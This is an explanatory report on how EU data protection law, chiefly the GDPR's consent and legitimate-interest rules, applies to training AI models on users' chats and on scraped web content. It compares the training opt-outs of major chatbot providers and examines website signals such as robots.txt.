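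The Austrian campaign group noyb has collected evidence that people's choices under "consent or pay" offers do not reflect what they want. According to noyb's *Pay or Okay Report* (2025), only 0.16% to 7% of participants in studies expressed some acceptance of tracking or advertising, yet industry papers report that 99% to 99.9% of users consent when the alternative is to pay. noyb (2024) put the cost of refusing on Germany's 100 most popular websites at €1,528.87 a year.

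noyb's *'Pay or Okay' study* (2025) tested what happens when people have another way to refuse tracking. Its online experiment gave 510 people in Austria a third option, general advertising without tracking (CADE, *noyb study finds users prefer non-tracking options when genuinely available*). Participants preferred that option. noyb campaigns against pay-or-consent offers, and someone who dislikes tracking may still sincerely prefer it to paying. But the experiment suggests that near-universal consent depends on the lack of a free way to refuse.

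A chatbot that is free for people who allow training and charges everyone else would offer much the same choice as the platforms in the EDPB's opinion. The opinion covers only behavioural advertising on large platforms, but most of its reasoning also applies to training. The case for a fee may even be weaker, because advertising pays for a free service and a user who refuses it reduces the company's income, while a user who refuses training only deprives the company of some training text. That makes it harder to argue that a fee is "necessary".

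### People whom the request never reaches

Opt-in works only when a company can ask people for consent, and it cannot ask the people who wrote most scraped text. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the same obstacle rules out explicit consent, which could otherwise lift the ban on processing sensitive data. A law that allowed training only with consent would therefore keep most scraped personal data out of models. Some supporters of opt-in would welcome that, but it is a much bigger change than adding a consent question to an app.

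In the chat about multiple sclerosis, too, the provider can ask only the user for consent. To rely on consent for the friend's diagnosis, it would have to prove that the friend agreed. The Bundeskartellamt ruling makes it difficult to treat the friend's data as incidental. In the part of the ruling about data from other websites and apps, the CJEU held that the ban on processing special category data applies whether the information concerns a user of the social network or anyone else.

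The provider could rely on consent for the user and on legitimate interest for the people the user mentions. Legitimate interest might cover a remark about a colleague's taste in music, but it does not lift the ban on processing health data. Alternatively, the provider could remove names and sensitive details before training, but automated tools miss some of them, and a friend may be identifiable without a name.

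Opt-in consent is harder to apply to group conversations. If a provider needed everyone's agreement, a single refusal would exclude the whole conversation. In a group of five who decide independently, each with a 50% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>). If one member's agreement were enough, that person would be deciding for the other four.

### Withdrawal after training

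People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. The EDPB describes a music festival that breaks this rule by obtaining consent with one click but accepting withdrawals only by telephone during office hours. A chatbot provider can comply by putting a switch in the settings, but undoing what a model has already learned is much harder.

If the man withdraws his consent after a training run has finished, the run stays lawful, but the provider must not train later models on his chats and must delete its copies unless another purpose with its own legal basis justifies keeping them. The provider need do nothing about the existing model unless it contains his personal data, which is an unresolved question. If it does, storing and running the model is further processing of his data, for which the provider no longer has consent, and the provider would face the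 same choice between retraining and unlearning as after an erasure request.

The Board's consent guidelines do not let a developer switch retrospectively to legitimate interest when its consent runs into problems. A developer that chooses opt-in therefore risks having a trained model and no legal basis for having trained it if a regulator later finds the consent request defective. A developer that relies on legitimate interest and fails the test faces the same problem, but that basis does not depend on each user's continuing agreement. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid opt-in even if they expect many people to say yes.

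For consent to be informed, people need to know these limits before they agree. A provider could tell them plainly that withdrawing consent will not change models it has already trained. It could also wait a few weeks before training on new chats, so that people who regret their choice can withdraw their data before it is used.

### Where opt-in is in use or recommended

Providers of business chatbots commonly exclude customers' data from training unless the customer opts in. The customer is usually an employer, however, and its decision does not count as its employees' consent. The EDPB doubts that employees can freely consent to most processing by their employer, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer that opts in would therefore normally need another legal basis for its staff's data.

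If an online service for children relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for anyone under 16, although EU countries may set the age as low as 13. A company can avoid needing parental consent by leaving minors' accounts out of training, as Meta did when it limited its EU plans to adults' public posts.

End-to-end encryption guarantees that only the sender and recipients can read a message, not the company that carries it. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) conclude that using such messages to train a model shared by many users is incompatible with this guarantee. The guarantee covers anything someone could learn about a message, not just its exact words, and a model trained on messages may reveal something about them to outsiders. On this view, an opt-in would not make such training compatible with the encryption.

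Knodel and colleagues recommend opt-in for a different purpose, using the AI assistants that companies add to messaging apps. They say these assistants should generally be off by default, and that before turning them on, a company should consider how precisely people can choose, how a group gives consent, and how to manage consent over time. The EDPB advises refreshing consent at appropriate intervals and giving people all the information again. This seems especially useful for training, because a person who agreed to help improve a chatbot may feel differently about a later, much more capable model. In early 2025 the major platforms did not train on encrypted messages, but Knodel and colleagues warned that a shortage of good training text could lead them to reconsider.

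The EU may also require opt-in when gatekeepers combine data from different services. Draft guidelines that the Commission and the EDPB published in October 2025 require separate consent for this, even for AI training, and do not allow gatekeepers to rely on legitimate interest, according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*. Training on data from a single service appears to fall outside this rule. Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) reported in May that the Commission expected a final version by the end of 2026. BEUC (2025) welcomed the initiative. ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to regulation, predicted a new wave of consent pop-ups, like the cookie banners the Commission is trying to reduce.

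### Is privacy consent mostly a fiction?

noyb regards a consent system as manipulative if the share of people who agree does not match what people truly want. By that standard, opt-in with no fee or penalty for refusing is the best of the three models, because silence never counts as a yes. Solove agrees that silence tells a company nothing, and considers opt-in better than treating inaction as consent. But he argues that most opt-in consent is fictional too.

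Solove argues mainly that people cannot make good decisions about consent, however carefully a company asks. One study he cites estimated that reading privacy policies would take a person about 201 hours a year, and understanding them is harder still. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years and writes that he cannot confidently decide whether to share information about his life on Facebook. With thousands of organisations asking, people click "accept" to make the request go away. Solove adds that opt-in can make matters worse, because a company with a recorded click may feel entitled to do more with the data than one that knows its claim to consent is doubtful.

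Solove would keep consent, since some people willingly trade data for free services, but he proposes that the law treat most of it as "murky consent", which would give a company only weak and limited permission. The company would have to ask in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks. He applies this to AI training. Many people would accept a new clause that allowed it, but their acceptance would not count if they could not reasonably have expected that use, whether the company had used opt-in or opt-out.

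In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, an invited reply, the law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy (2024) accepts much of this but thinks the law can still make consent more meaningful. She objects to Solove's suggestion that companies should need stronger forms of consent only when the risks are higher, partly because it is unclear where high risk begins. She thinks American contract law offers a better standard. Some courts now examine what a customer saw on the screen, and one refused to presume that a person who clicks a box has noticed text that requires scrolling or following a link. This approach would address a training clause hidden in the terms, but it would not help someone who reads a clear request and still cannot tell what a future model might reveal.

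Some of Solove's objections apply less to training under the GDPR. Most people use only a few chatbots and social platforms, so they would face far fewer training requests than cookie banners. Consent also gives a company less power under EU law than he fears. The EDPB stresses in its opinion on consent or pay that a company with consent must still process data fairly and use no more than it needs. Solove supports his claim that opt-in emboldens companies mainly with the example of cookie banners, not with evidence of how companies behave.

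His proposal does have one advantage over any improvement to the consent screen, because it could protect the friend with multiple sclerosis, whom no provider will ever ask for consent. Murky consent would be invalid if it created an unreasonable risk of harm to individuals or to society.

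## Opt-out by account setting and by website signal

Most large chatbot providers train on users' chats by default, without first asking for consent, and let users turn this off in a setting. Someone whose words appear on another person's website has no such setting, but the site's owner can publish a signal that AI companies' crawlers should keep out. People call both opt-outs, but the user controls the account setting, while the site's owner, or quite often the company that supplies the site's software, controls the signal.

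### One refusal from start to finish

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats with its chatbot, Claude, only if they had explicitly opted in. In August 2025 it announced the end of that rule, and existing users began to see a pop-up window. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, they had until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide whether to allow training. After that date, anyone who had not decided had to do so before using Claude again.

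Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2025), classes it as a switch from opt-in to opt-out, and heise online's headline, *Opt-out required*, also describes it as an opt-out. A forced choice doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a user who ignored the window did not agree to anything. If the switch is already on when the window opens, a user who clicks "accept" to get back to work has allowed training without any clear act, and the GDPR does not treat that as consent.

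Suppose the man left training on, asked about his friend in January 2026 and changed his mind in March. He can turn training off in his privacy settings at any time, and Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* that it will then use neither his new chats nor his earlier ones for future training. But the chat about his friend stays in any training run already under way and in any model already trained on it. His refusal therefore came too late if a run that used the chat began between January and March, and he has no way of knowing whether one did.

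A user's choice about training also affects how long Anthropic keeps the text. If the user allows training, the company may keep a de-identified copy in its training pipelines for up to five years. For users who refuse, it said in 2025 that it would continue its existing 30-day retention period. According to the newer page, Anthropic removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it.

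The five-year period and the training applied only to chats that users started or resumed after they allowed training. A conversation from 2024 stays out unless the man reopens it. If he does, Anthropic can presumably use what he wrote in 2024 as well, because it trains on entire conversations. The company uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but such tools miss some names and might miss the friend's.

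If a user who has opted out of training clicks the thumbs-up under an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user ID and may still train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The stored conversation includes anything the user wrote about other people, even if the user meant only to rate one answer.

Anthropic may also use conversations that its automated systems flag for safety review, including to train the models its safeguards team uses to detect abuse. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. The systems evidently flag some innocent chats, since Anthropic promised that users' data would help reduce false alarms.

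Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, whatever the user's setting. An incognito chat would have been the simplest way to protect the friend, but the man would have had to think of it before he asked.

### What six companies disclosed in 2025

King and colleagues studied the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the American market. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to further policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that users see only there. They collected 28 documents in total.

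The researchers labelled these by hand according to the practices each passage disclosed. They took most of their categories from California's privacy law and some from the GDPR, and added new ones for matters such as training data. A second member of the team checked each person's labels. The main results were:

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
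| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out of this | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses chats to personalise answers | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts users aged 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues write in their summary that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, but their table marks Amazon "Not Specified". Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, under which Amazon may review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". It is reasonable to infer training from that notice, but the evidence is weaker than for the other five companies.

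The text and the table are also inconsistent on whether Google offers a clear way to opt out and whether Amazon accepts teenagers, and a footnote describes Anthropic as moving from opt-out to opt-in. These unresolved details do not affect the main finding.

Privacy policies show what companies disclose but don't prove what they do. The disclosures were also hard to piece together, and the researchers needed six documents for OpenAI alone. Companies often describe important practices in help pages instead of the main policy. They usually email customers about major changes to the policy, but not about changes to the help pages.

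Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and sensitive data from chats before training. It also excluded signed-in users under 18, while Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. OpenAI labelled its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues think was designed to make people feel guilty about refusing.

Every company that mentioned the GDPR in these documents relied on legitimate interest for its data collection, not on the switch.

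### What has changed by late 2026

OpenAI still trains on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. In *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026), OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations after a user opts out. On that wording, a ChatGPT user who opts out in March cannot count on OpenAI to exclude a chat from January, whereas a Claude user can count on Anthropic to do so.

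ChatGPT users can opt out of training through a switch in the app or a request in OpenAI's privacy portal. Under the March terms, only the portal request also covers Sora, the company's video app. Users can also keep a single conversation out of training by opening a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI may keep for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves that chat, the account's usual training setting applies to it.

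Google made the biggest change. Until November 2026, one Gemini setting, Keep Activity, controlled both whether Google saved a person's chats and whether it trained on them, so people who refused training also lost their chat history and some features. The setting was on by default for adults, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), the anoni.net community's summary of Google's help pages. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that Google announced separate settings on 17 November and planned to introduce them worldwide over the following weeks. At the end of the month, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *You can soon block Google's AI from training on your Search history* that Google planned a similar switch for Search.

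The same update is worse for people who want Google to store as little as possible. With history off, Google used to keep chats for 72 hours, but it will now keep them for around two months.

Google also continues to use chats for other purposes when a user opts out of training. In May 2026 Google stated that, with Keep Activity off, it still used chats to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. The setting also did not stop Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

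The three companies' terms for personal accounts compare as follows:

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to refuse | Privacy settings, or at sign-up | Switch in the app, or a request in the privacy portal | Keep Activity until November 2026, then a separate training setting |
| Chats from before the refusal | Left out of future training | The promise covers only new chats | Before the November change, the promise covered only future chats |
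| Main limits | Feedback and chats flagged for safety review | The switch in the app does not cover Sora | Feedback takes in the last 24 hours of chats; human review for protection continues |
| Option for a single chat | Incognito chat | Temporary Chat | Temporary Chat |

Some Gemini users can also connect other Google services, such as Gmail, Photos and Contacts. If they do, Google may train generative models on the data, according to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*. The data includes emails and the phone numbers, addresses and birthdays of a user's contacts. Information about the friend with multiple sclerosis could therefore enter the training data through an address book or an old email, and the friend has no setting to prevent this.

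Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use chats by default. It also reports that Meta's rules vary by country and that users in the EU have a right to object. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, also found that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations unless the consumers opt out.

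Users can't easily check whether an opt-out has worked, or even whether it has lasted. In September 2026, people on the forum Hacker News complained that ChatGPT's training switch had turned itself back on after an app update or a change of plan. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on a small blog, collected these reports, along with some from EU users whose switch had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Nobody has confirmed the reports, and the users may have misremembered the setting, but checking the switch again after an update takes little effort.

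### Consumer and business accounts

If the man had typed the same question into his employer's chatbot account, the provider probably would not have trained on it, even if he had changed no settings. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, although it invites organisations to share some of it. Google needs the subscribing organisation's permission to train on chats from qualifying Workspace accounts. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default but makes an exception for feedback, so an employee who clicks a thumbs-up can still allow a conversation to be used for training.

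King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which consumers must opt out and "paying customers" have privacy by default. But the default depends more on the type of contract than on payment. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the paid Pro and Max plans, and Google's help pages on training make no distinction between free users and subscribers. Individuals who pay therefore still have to opt out, while organisations with commercial contracts don't, even if both enter the same private information, such as a friend's illness.

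Even business customers don't fully control how long a provider keeps their data. Some had arranged for Anthropic to retain none of it, but from June 2026 Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days' storage of prompts and answers for its most capable models, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The rule was for safety monitoring, not training. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed the rule in November and that enterprise customers can now keep these records on their own servers.

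### How a website refuses

A crawler that follows the usual conventions requests a site's robots.txt before it copies anything else. The owner uses the file to name crawlers and list the parts of the site that each should avoid. An owner who wants to refuse training might publish the following:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

In the first two lines, the site owner tells GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to avoid the whole site. The other two lines apply to all other crawlers and use Content Signals, an addition to robots.txt that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. Here the owner allows the pages to be used for search but not for training.

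Site owners who block crawlers by name need to know the name of each one. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a study of five European countries, found that 20% to 42% of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name listed only one operator's crawlers. Between 47% and 82% did not block CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. Any developer can train on Common Crawl's copies, including a company whose own crawler the site blocks.

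Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The TDM Reservation Protocol lets a site's owner reserve the right to mine its content by declaring this in a file, in the technical header sent with each page or in the page's code. The declaration applies to everyone, so the owner does not have to name anyone. Very few sites use the protocol. In Lawenda's data, it was the main signal for at most 1.73% of the sites that opted out in any country.

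These signals originated in site management and copyright. EU copyright law allows anyone, including a commercial AI developer, to mine works they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use, for example in machine-readable form. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. The signals were not designed to let people object to the use of information about them, though a site's refusal may carry some weight in the balancing test.

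### The site owner's choice and the author's

At least three people have a stake in the 2009 cycling forum post. The woman who wrote it probably holds the copyright. The former colleague she named has no rights in the text, but both of them are data subjects. The forum's operator may be neither of them, and only the operator can edit the site's robots.txt.

The woman and her colleague both benefit, without having asked, if the operator blocks AI crawlers, but neither can use the file to overrule an operator who allows crawlers or sells a licence to the forum's content. The operator could not easily represent their wishes, since a single forum page may hold posts by dozens of people who disagree about training. If somebody has quoted the post on another site, that site's file applies to the copy.

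Even in copyright law, it can be unclear whose refusal a website signal expresses. Lawenda describes a German case about the image dataset LAION in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg treated an image agency's reservation of rights as the photographer's own, because the agency was a licensee under a contract. An appeal was still pending in October 2026. People who post on a forum seldom have such a contract, and people who merely appear in a post have none.

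### Delegated consent

Often the site's owner has not made a choice either. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, and reached 3,445,751 sites. The study collected each site's signals. To estimate whether the owner or a vendor had set them, it compared the site's robots.txt with the templates that software and hosting companies supply and with the files on other sites.

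The share of sites that opted out was low, ranging from 0.70% on the German list to 3.82% on the Czech list. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list and 15% to 20% on the other three. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for these defaults, which are signals that a platform sets on behalf of its users.

Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from one company, Shoptet, whose software runs online shops. Its default line allows search but not training. Of 25 shops that Lawenda checked in Common Crawl's archive, 23 got the line between early August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it in a single release. Without that line, 0.84% of the Czech sites and 0.88% of the Slovak ones would have opted out, similar to the rates elsewhere.

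Website owners rarely block AI crawlers when they have to turn the block on themselves. Cloudflare offers a ready-made robots.txt that customers must switch on, and at most 2.09% of the sites it serves used it. On Squarespace, a website builder with a similar option, 0.19% of sites did. By contrast, 95.2% of shops on the Polish platform IdoSell, which blocks AI crawlers by default, had the block in place. For Shoptet, the share was between 60% and 67% in the three countries where most of its shops are.

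These vendors serve different kinds of customers, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that customer differences are unlikely to explain most of it. It is less clear what the shop owners want. About 1% of Shoptet shops carried a line permitting all uses. The other owners may be content with refusing or may never have noticed, and Lawenda did not survey them.

The figures for Common Crawl's lists also exaggerate the vendors' role, because sites that block CCBot seldom appear on these lists. To check this, Lawenda drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. In that sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list, and vendor defaults produced 30% of the opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list.

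These opt-outs probably protect less personal data than their number suggests, because a shop's product pages contain little about private individuals apart from the occasional customer review. If vendors of forum or blogging software refused training by default, they would protect many more private individuals. Chatbot providers allow training by default on the far more personal material that their users type.

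### Which sites refuse and which crawlers obey

Refusals became common first on large, professionally run sites. According to Lawenda's summary, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites in three collections of training text and found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 that supplied the most text, against 3.4% of a random sample. News publishers moved especially fast. Fletcher (2024), whom Lawenda also cites, found that 48% of the leading news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

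In 2026, sites on a list of the world's most popular domains still opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. Small sites may want to stay visible in AI search, or their owners may not know they can opt out. Either way, a little-known cycling forum is less likely to opt out than a national newspaper, although its members' posts may be more personal.

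A signal also works only if the crawler's operator respects it. Common Crawl appears to do so. In the Slovak sample, 2.75% of the sites missing from its list blocked CCBot, against 0.35% of those on it, as one would expect if the crawler obeys blocks. This is good evidence for one crawler but not for others. A large compliance study, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim et al., 2025), found that scrapers do not always comply.

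Website owners who don't want to rely on compliance can have a company such as Cloudflare use its network to stop crawlers from receiving their pages. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains whether they want this. These blocks don't appear in the files Lawenda collected, so the study may well understate how much is decided by infrastructure companies.

Neither a signal nor a network block affects copies that already exist. If the cycling forum's operator blocked every AI crawler tomorrow, the 2009 post would remain in any archive or training set that had already collected it.

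## Legitimate interest and its three-part test

Under the GDPR, companies that train on users' chats by default or on scraped forum posts usually rely on legitimate interest, because they don't have valid consent from users who never changed the default setting or from the people who wrote the posts. Relying on it requires a company to meet three conditions. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need personal data to do so, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override that interest. The company should assess and document this before it starts processing the data. It normally doesn't need approval, but a regulator may later disagree with its assessment.

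The main guidance on the test is only partly final. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024, on AI models, in December 2024, and the final version of Guidelines 1/2024, on legitimate interest in general, on 10 November 2026. Guidelines 03/2026, on scraping, are still a draft, which the EDPB put out for comment on 7 July 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year. The CNIL's guidance, dated January 2026, gives only the French authority's view. None of these documents binds a court. The law may also change, since EU member states voted in October 2026 for an amendment that, according to noyb's *AI*, would create "massive loopholes" for AI.

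### Why consent rarely works for scraping

In the draft on scraping, the EDPB writes that consent "would most probably not be an applicable legal basis". One reason is that a company must obtain consent before it collects the data, but a scraper finds out whose data a forum contains only by collecting it. Even then, it may have only a nickname and no way to contact the person.

Posting something on an open page is not consent to scraping for AI training either, because consent covers a specific purpose. The colleague the woman named in her 2009 cycling forum post may not even know the post exists.

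A scraper also cannot treat a missing robots.txt as consent, because the forum's operator, not the woman or her colleague, failed to create the file. If the file exists, it can still count against the scraper because it affects what people can reasonably expect.

### A lawful, clear and real interest

Suppose a company wants to scrape public forums to train a general-purpose chatbot and sell subscriptions to it. It first has to name its interest, which is the wider benefit it hopes to gain, here a chatbot business. This differs from its purpose, which is the specific reason for processing the data, here training a language model.

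The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real and present rather than speculative. A commercial interest can be legitimate, according to the CNIL, which cites a 2024 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice about the Dutch tennis association (C-621/22). The EDPB's opinion on AI models lists developing a conversational agent among the interests that may qualify. A company would fail this part of the test if the law prohibited the system it wanted to build, or if it were only storing personal data in case it became useful.

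A general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for its developer to list. The EDPB and the CNIL therefore recommend describing the objective of development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal use or for others. Our company can easily do that, but vague wording can weaken its case in the balancing test, where the CNIL gives more weight to a precisely defined interest and little to one as broad as "providing new services to its users".

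The Belgian lawyer Etienne Wery reports in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (2026) that the final guidelines recognise commercial interests more clearly than the 2024 draft did, but accept that some legitimate interests weigh more than others. The first condition will therefore stop few chatbot developers, and most disputes will be about the other two.

### Whether a less intrusive way exists

Processing is necessary only if the data helps the company achieve its purpose and no equally effective method would be less intrusive. Forum posts plainly help a company build a chatbot, but if it could do so with a model that involved no personal data, the EDPB would consider the processing unnecessary.

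A lot depends on how good the alternative has to be. In the final guidelines, the EDPB rules out legitimate interest only if other means would work "just as effectively". However, a footnote in the opinion quotes a stricter view. In a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, argued that an alternative need only "perform adequately", even if the more intrusive system works better. A chatbot trained on licensed books, public-domain text and heavily filtered forums would probably be adequate, but it might be worse at slang or at explaining how to fix an old gear hub. The company might have to accept that loss under the Advocate General's standard, but it would not have to under the guidelines.

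The company must also consider whether each kind of data is necessary. It needs examples of how people explain things, argue and console each other, but it doesn't need to know who lost her job or where. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, which it considers particularly suitable for language models, where the actual details often don't matter.

In the draft, the EDPB also says that before scraping, the company should define precise criteria, consider synthetic data (artificial text made to resemble real text) and exclude sites that are used mainly by minors or that clearly oppose scraping. During and after collection, it should filter out details with a recognisable format, such as phone and social security numbers. This filter would catch the woman's phone number, but not the sentence where she names her town and former employer.

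The EDPB does not object to large datasets as such, but says that narrowing the collection, instead of scraping the internet widely, "may be crucial" to meeting this condition. A company whose crawler follows every link would find it hard to show that it needed everything it copied. The CNIL also wants developers to take account of new techniques that allow training with less personal data, so a dataset that is necessary today might not be in a few years.

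### Weighing the company's interest against the users'

Even if the company limits itself to open forums and removes the details it can find, it must still weigh its interest against those of the people in the posts. There is no formula for this, and the benefits count as well as the risks. The CNIL gives more weight to a system that also serves other people, such as a transcription tool that helps people with disabilities fill in official forms. It also sees advantages for research and education in publishing a model openly with sufficient safeguards. The developer of a general chatbot can claim some benefits of this sort, but would have to specify them.

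The next factor is the nature of the data. The more private it is, the more it counts against the company. The EDPB treats location and financial data as highly private, although neither is special category data. Most posts on a cycling forum are about tyres and routes, but some reveal where people live, what they earn or, as in the woman's case, that they have lost their job.

The context also weighs against the company, which would copy posts that a very large number of people wrote over decades and has no relationship with any of them. In the draft, the EDPB reasons that scraping more sites interferes more with privacy. A company that collected only the last two years of posts from a few forums would have a better case than one that took everything.

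A model might recite a post or help someone identify its author. The EDPB is concerned about people who meant to write anonymously, especially if the model can also search the web, and about people who censor themselves because they feel watched. It wants companies to consider how likely each consequence is, given the safeguards in place. In the available research, models seem to reproduce little about most private individuals, which helps our company's case. The research on identification is less reassuring, because models are already good at linking pseudonymous accounts to real people. However, leaving the woman's post out of training would reduce that risk only slightly.

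The Court of Justice's Bundeskartellamt ruling, on Meta's combining of data from different sources, suggests how the court might weigh these factors. The court doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its impact and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. The EDPB quotes this passage in its opinion on AI models. Training is a different kind of processing, but a developer that gives "improving our models" as its interest should expect similar doubts.

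### What people on the forum can expect

Recital 47 of the GDPR ties people's expectations to the time and context in which a company collects their data. A scraper collects a post when it copies the page, not when the author writes it. On that reading, the test depends on what someone who posted in 2009 can expect now, even though nobody foresaw chatbots then. The EDPB seems to lean this way when it observes that, after recent developments in AI, people may be aware that others can collect and reuse what they publish.

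But the woman may have forgotten the post, and her colleague may never have seen it. In its opinion, the EDPB also considers whether people know their data is online. It adds that a company cannot create an expectation simply by mentioning training in its privacy policy. That seems right, particularly for a scraper, since the people on the forum have no reason to read its policy.

Two examples in the EDPB's scraping draft show how a platform's rules can change whether people can reasonably expect others to scrape their data for AI. In Example 4, a person uploads data to a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. The EDPB concludes that this person can reasonably expect it. In Example 5, the person cannot reasonably expect it because the platform blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated visitors)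 and tells users that it does not allow AI development with their data.

The cycling forum probably fits neither example, since in 2009 it would have had no reason to mention AI. If its operator blocked AI crawlers today, under the draft this would count against the company, but mainly if the forum's members knew about the block. The CNIL is stricter and holds that scraping cannot fall within people's reasonable expectations if the company ignores sites that object through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs, whether or not anyone noticed the objection.

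The scraping company Zyte, which has an obvious commercial interest, objects to giving the file this much legal weight. In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, its chief legal officer asks how far anyone should rely on a file built for robots to express a person's wishes, and warns of "accidental monopolies". The first point is fair, because the file is poor evidence of what each member wants. That doesn't mean scrapers should ignore it, since it may be the only sign they can read before copying the page.

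Examples 4 and 5 settle only what people can expect. Examples 6 and 7 concern the result of the whole balancing test, and the CNIL gives a useful example in which a forum's operator trains on its own users' posts. Applied to our case, the five look like this:

| Facts | Result |
|---|---|
| The forum is open to all, does not prohibit scraping and warns its users about it (Example 4) | Users can expect scraping for AI, which helps the company |
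| The forum blocks scrapers and tells users that it does not allow AI development with their data (Example 5) | Users cannot expect it, which counts against the company |
| The company takes no extra measures to protect the data or limit misuse (Example 6, about voice recordings for a voice generator) | It cannot rely on legitimate interest |
| The company uses only open text that the data subjects have manifestly made public, leaves out works whose rightholders object, limits memorisation and names its sources (Example 7) | It generally passes the balancing test |
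| The forum's operator trains an assistant that helps people search public posts, excludes private messages and puts an advance opt-out on the homepage (CNIL) | It generally passes the balancing test |

Example 7 describes a text generator much like the planned chatbot, but it may not help our company because its conditions are very strict. The developer uses "exclusively" sources in which the data subjects have manifestly made the content public themselves. The woman did that with the news about her job, but her colleague did not publish anything. Forum users often write about other people, so on a literal reading hardly any forum archive would qualify. The Board may have meant only that forum users must have published their posts openly, in which case the final version should say so.

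The operator has two advantages over a scraper. Its chatbot would help people find discussions, much as the forum already does, and it can show every user the opt-out. If the operator did not tell users about training when it collected their posts, it would still have to check that training is compatible with its original purpose.

### Safeguards and how much they count

A company that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add mitigating measures to reduce the effect on people. Some change what goes into the model. The CNIL recommends deleting rare or unusual records, removing duplicates, and using training methods such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Others restrict the model's output or who can use it. A company can also publish a list of the sites it has scraped, or open a help desk for people who find their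 details in a chatbot's answers.

The authorities' documents conflict on whether a safeguard counts in the balancing test if the law already requires it. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB warned against confusing mitigating measures with those that the GDPR already demands. It repeated this position in its scraping draft, and the CNIL shares it. On this view, removing phone numbers it doesn't need would not count in our company's favour, because data minimisation already requires their removal. According to Wery, safeguards that the GDPR requires do count under the final guidelines of November 2026.

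The scraping draft bases its rule on the 2024 version of those guidelines, so it needs revising on this point. The new approach makes sense as a way to measure harm, because the woman is equally protected whether the company removed her number voluntarily or because the law required it. The old approach gave companies a stronger reason to do more than the minimum, but it was difficult to apply. For example, the EDPB's opinion lists respecting robots.txt as a mitigating measure, while its scraping draft treats this as part of data minimisation.

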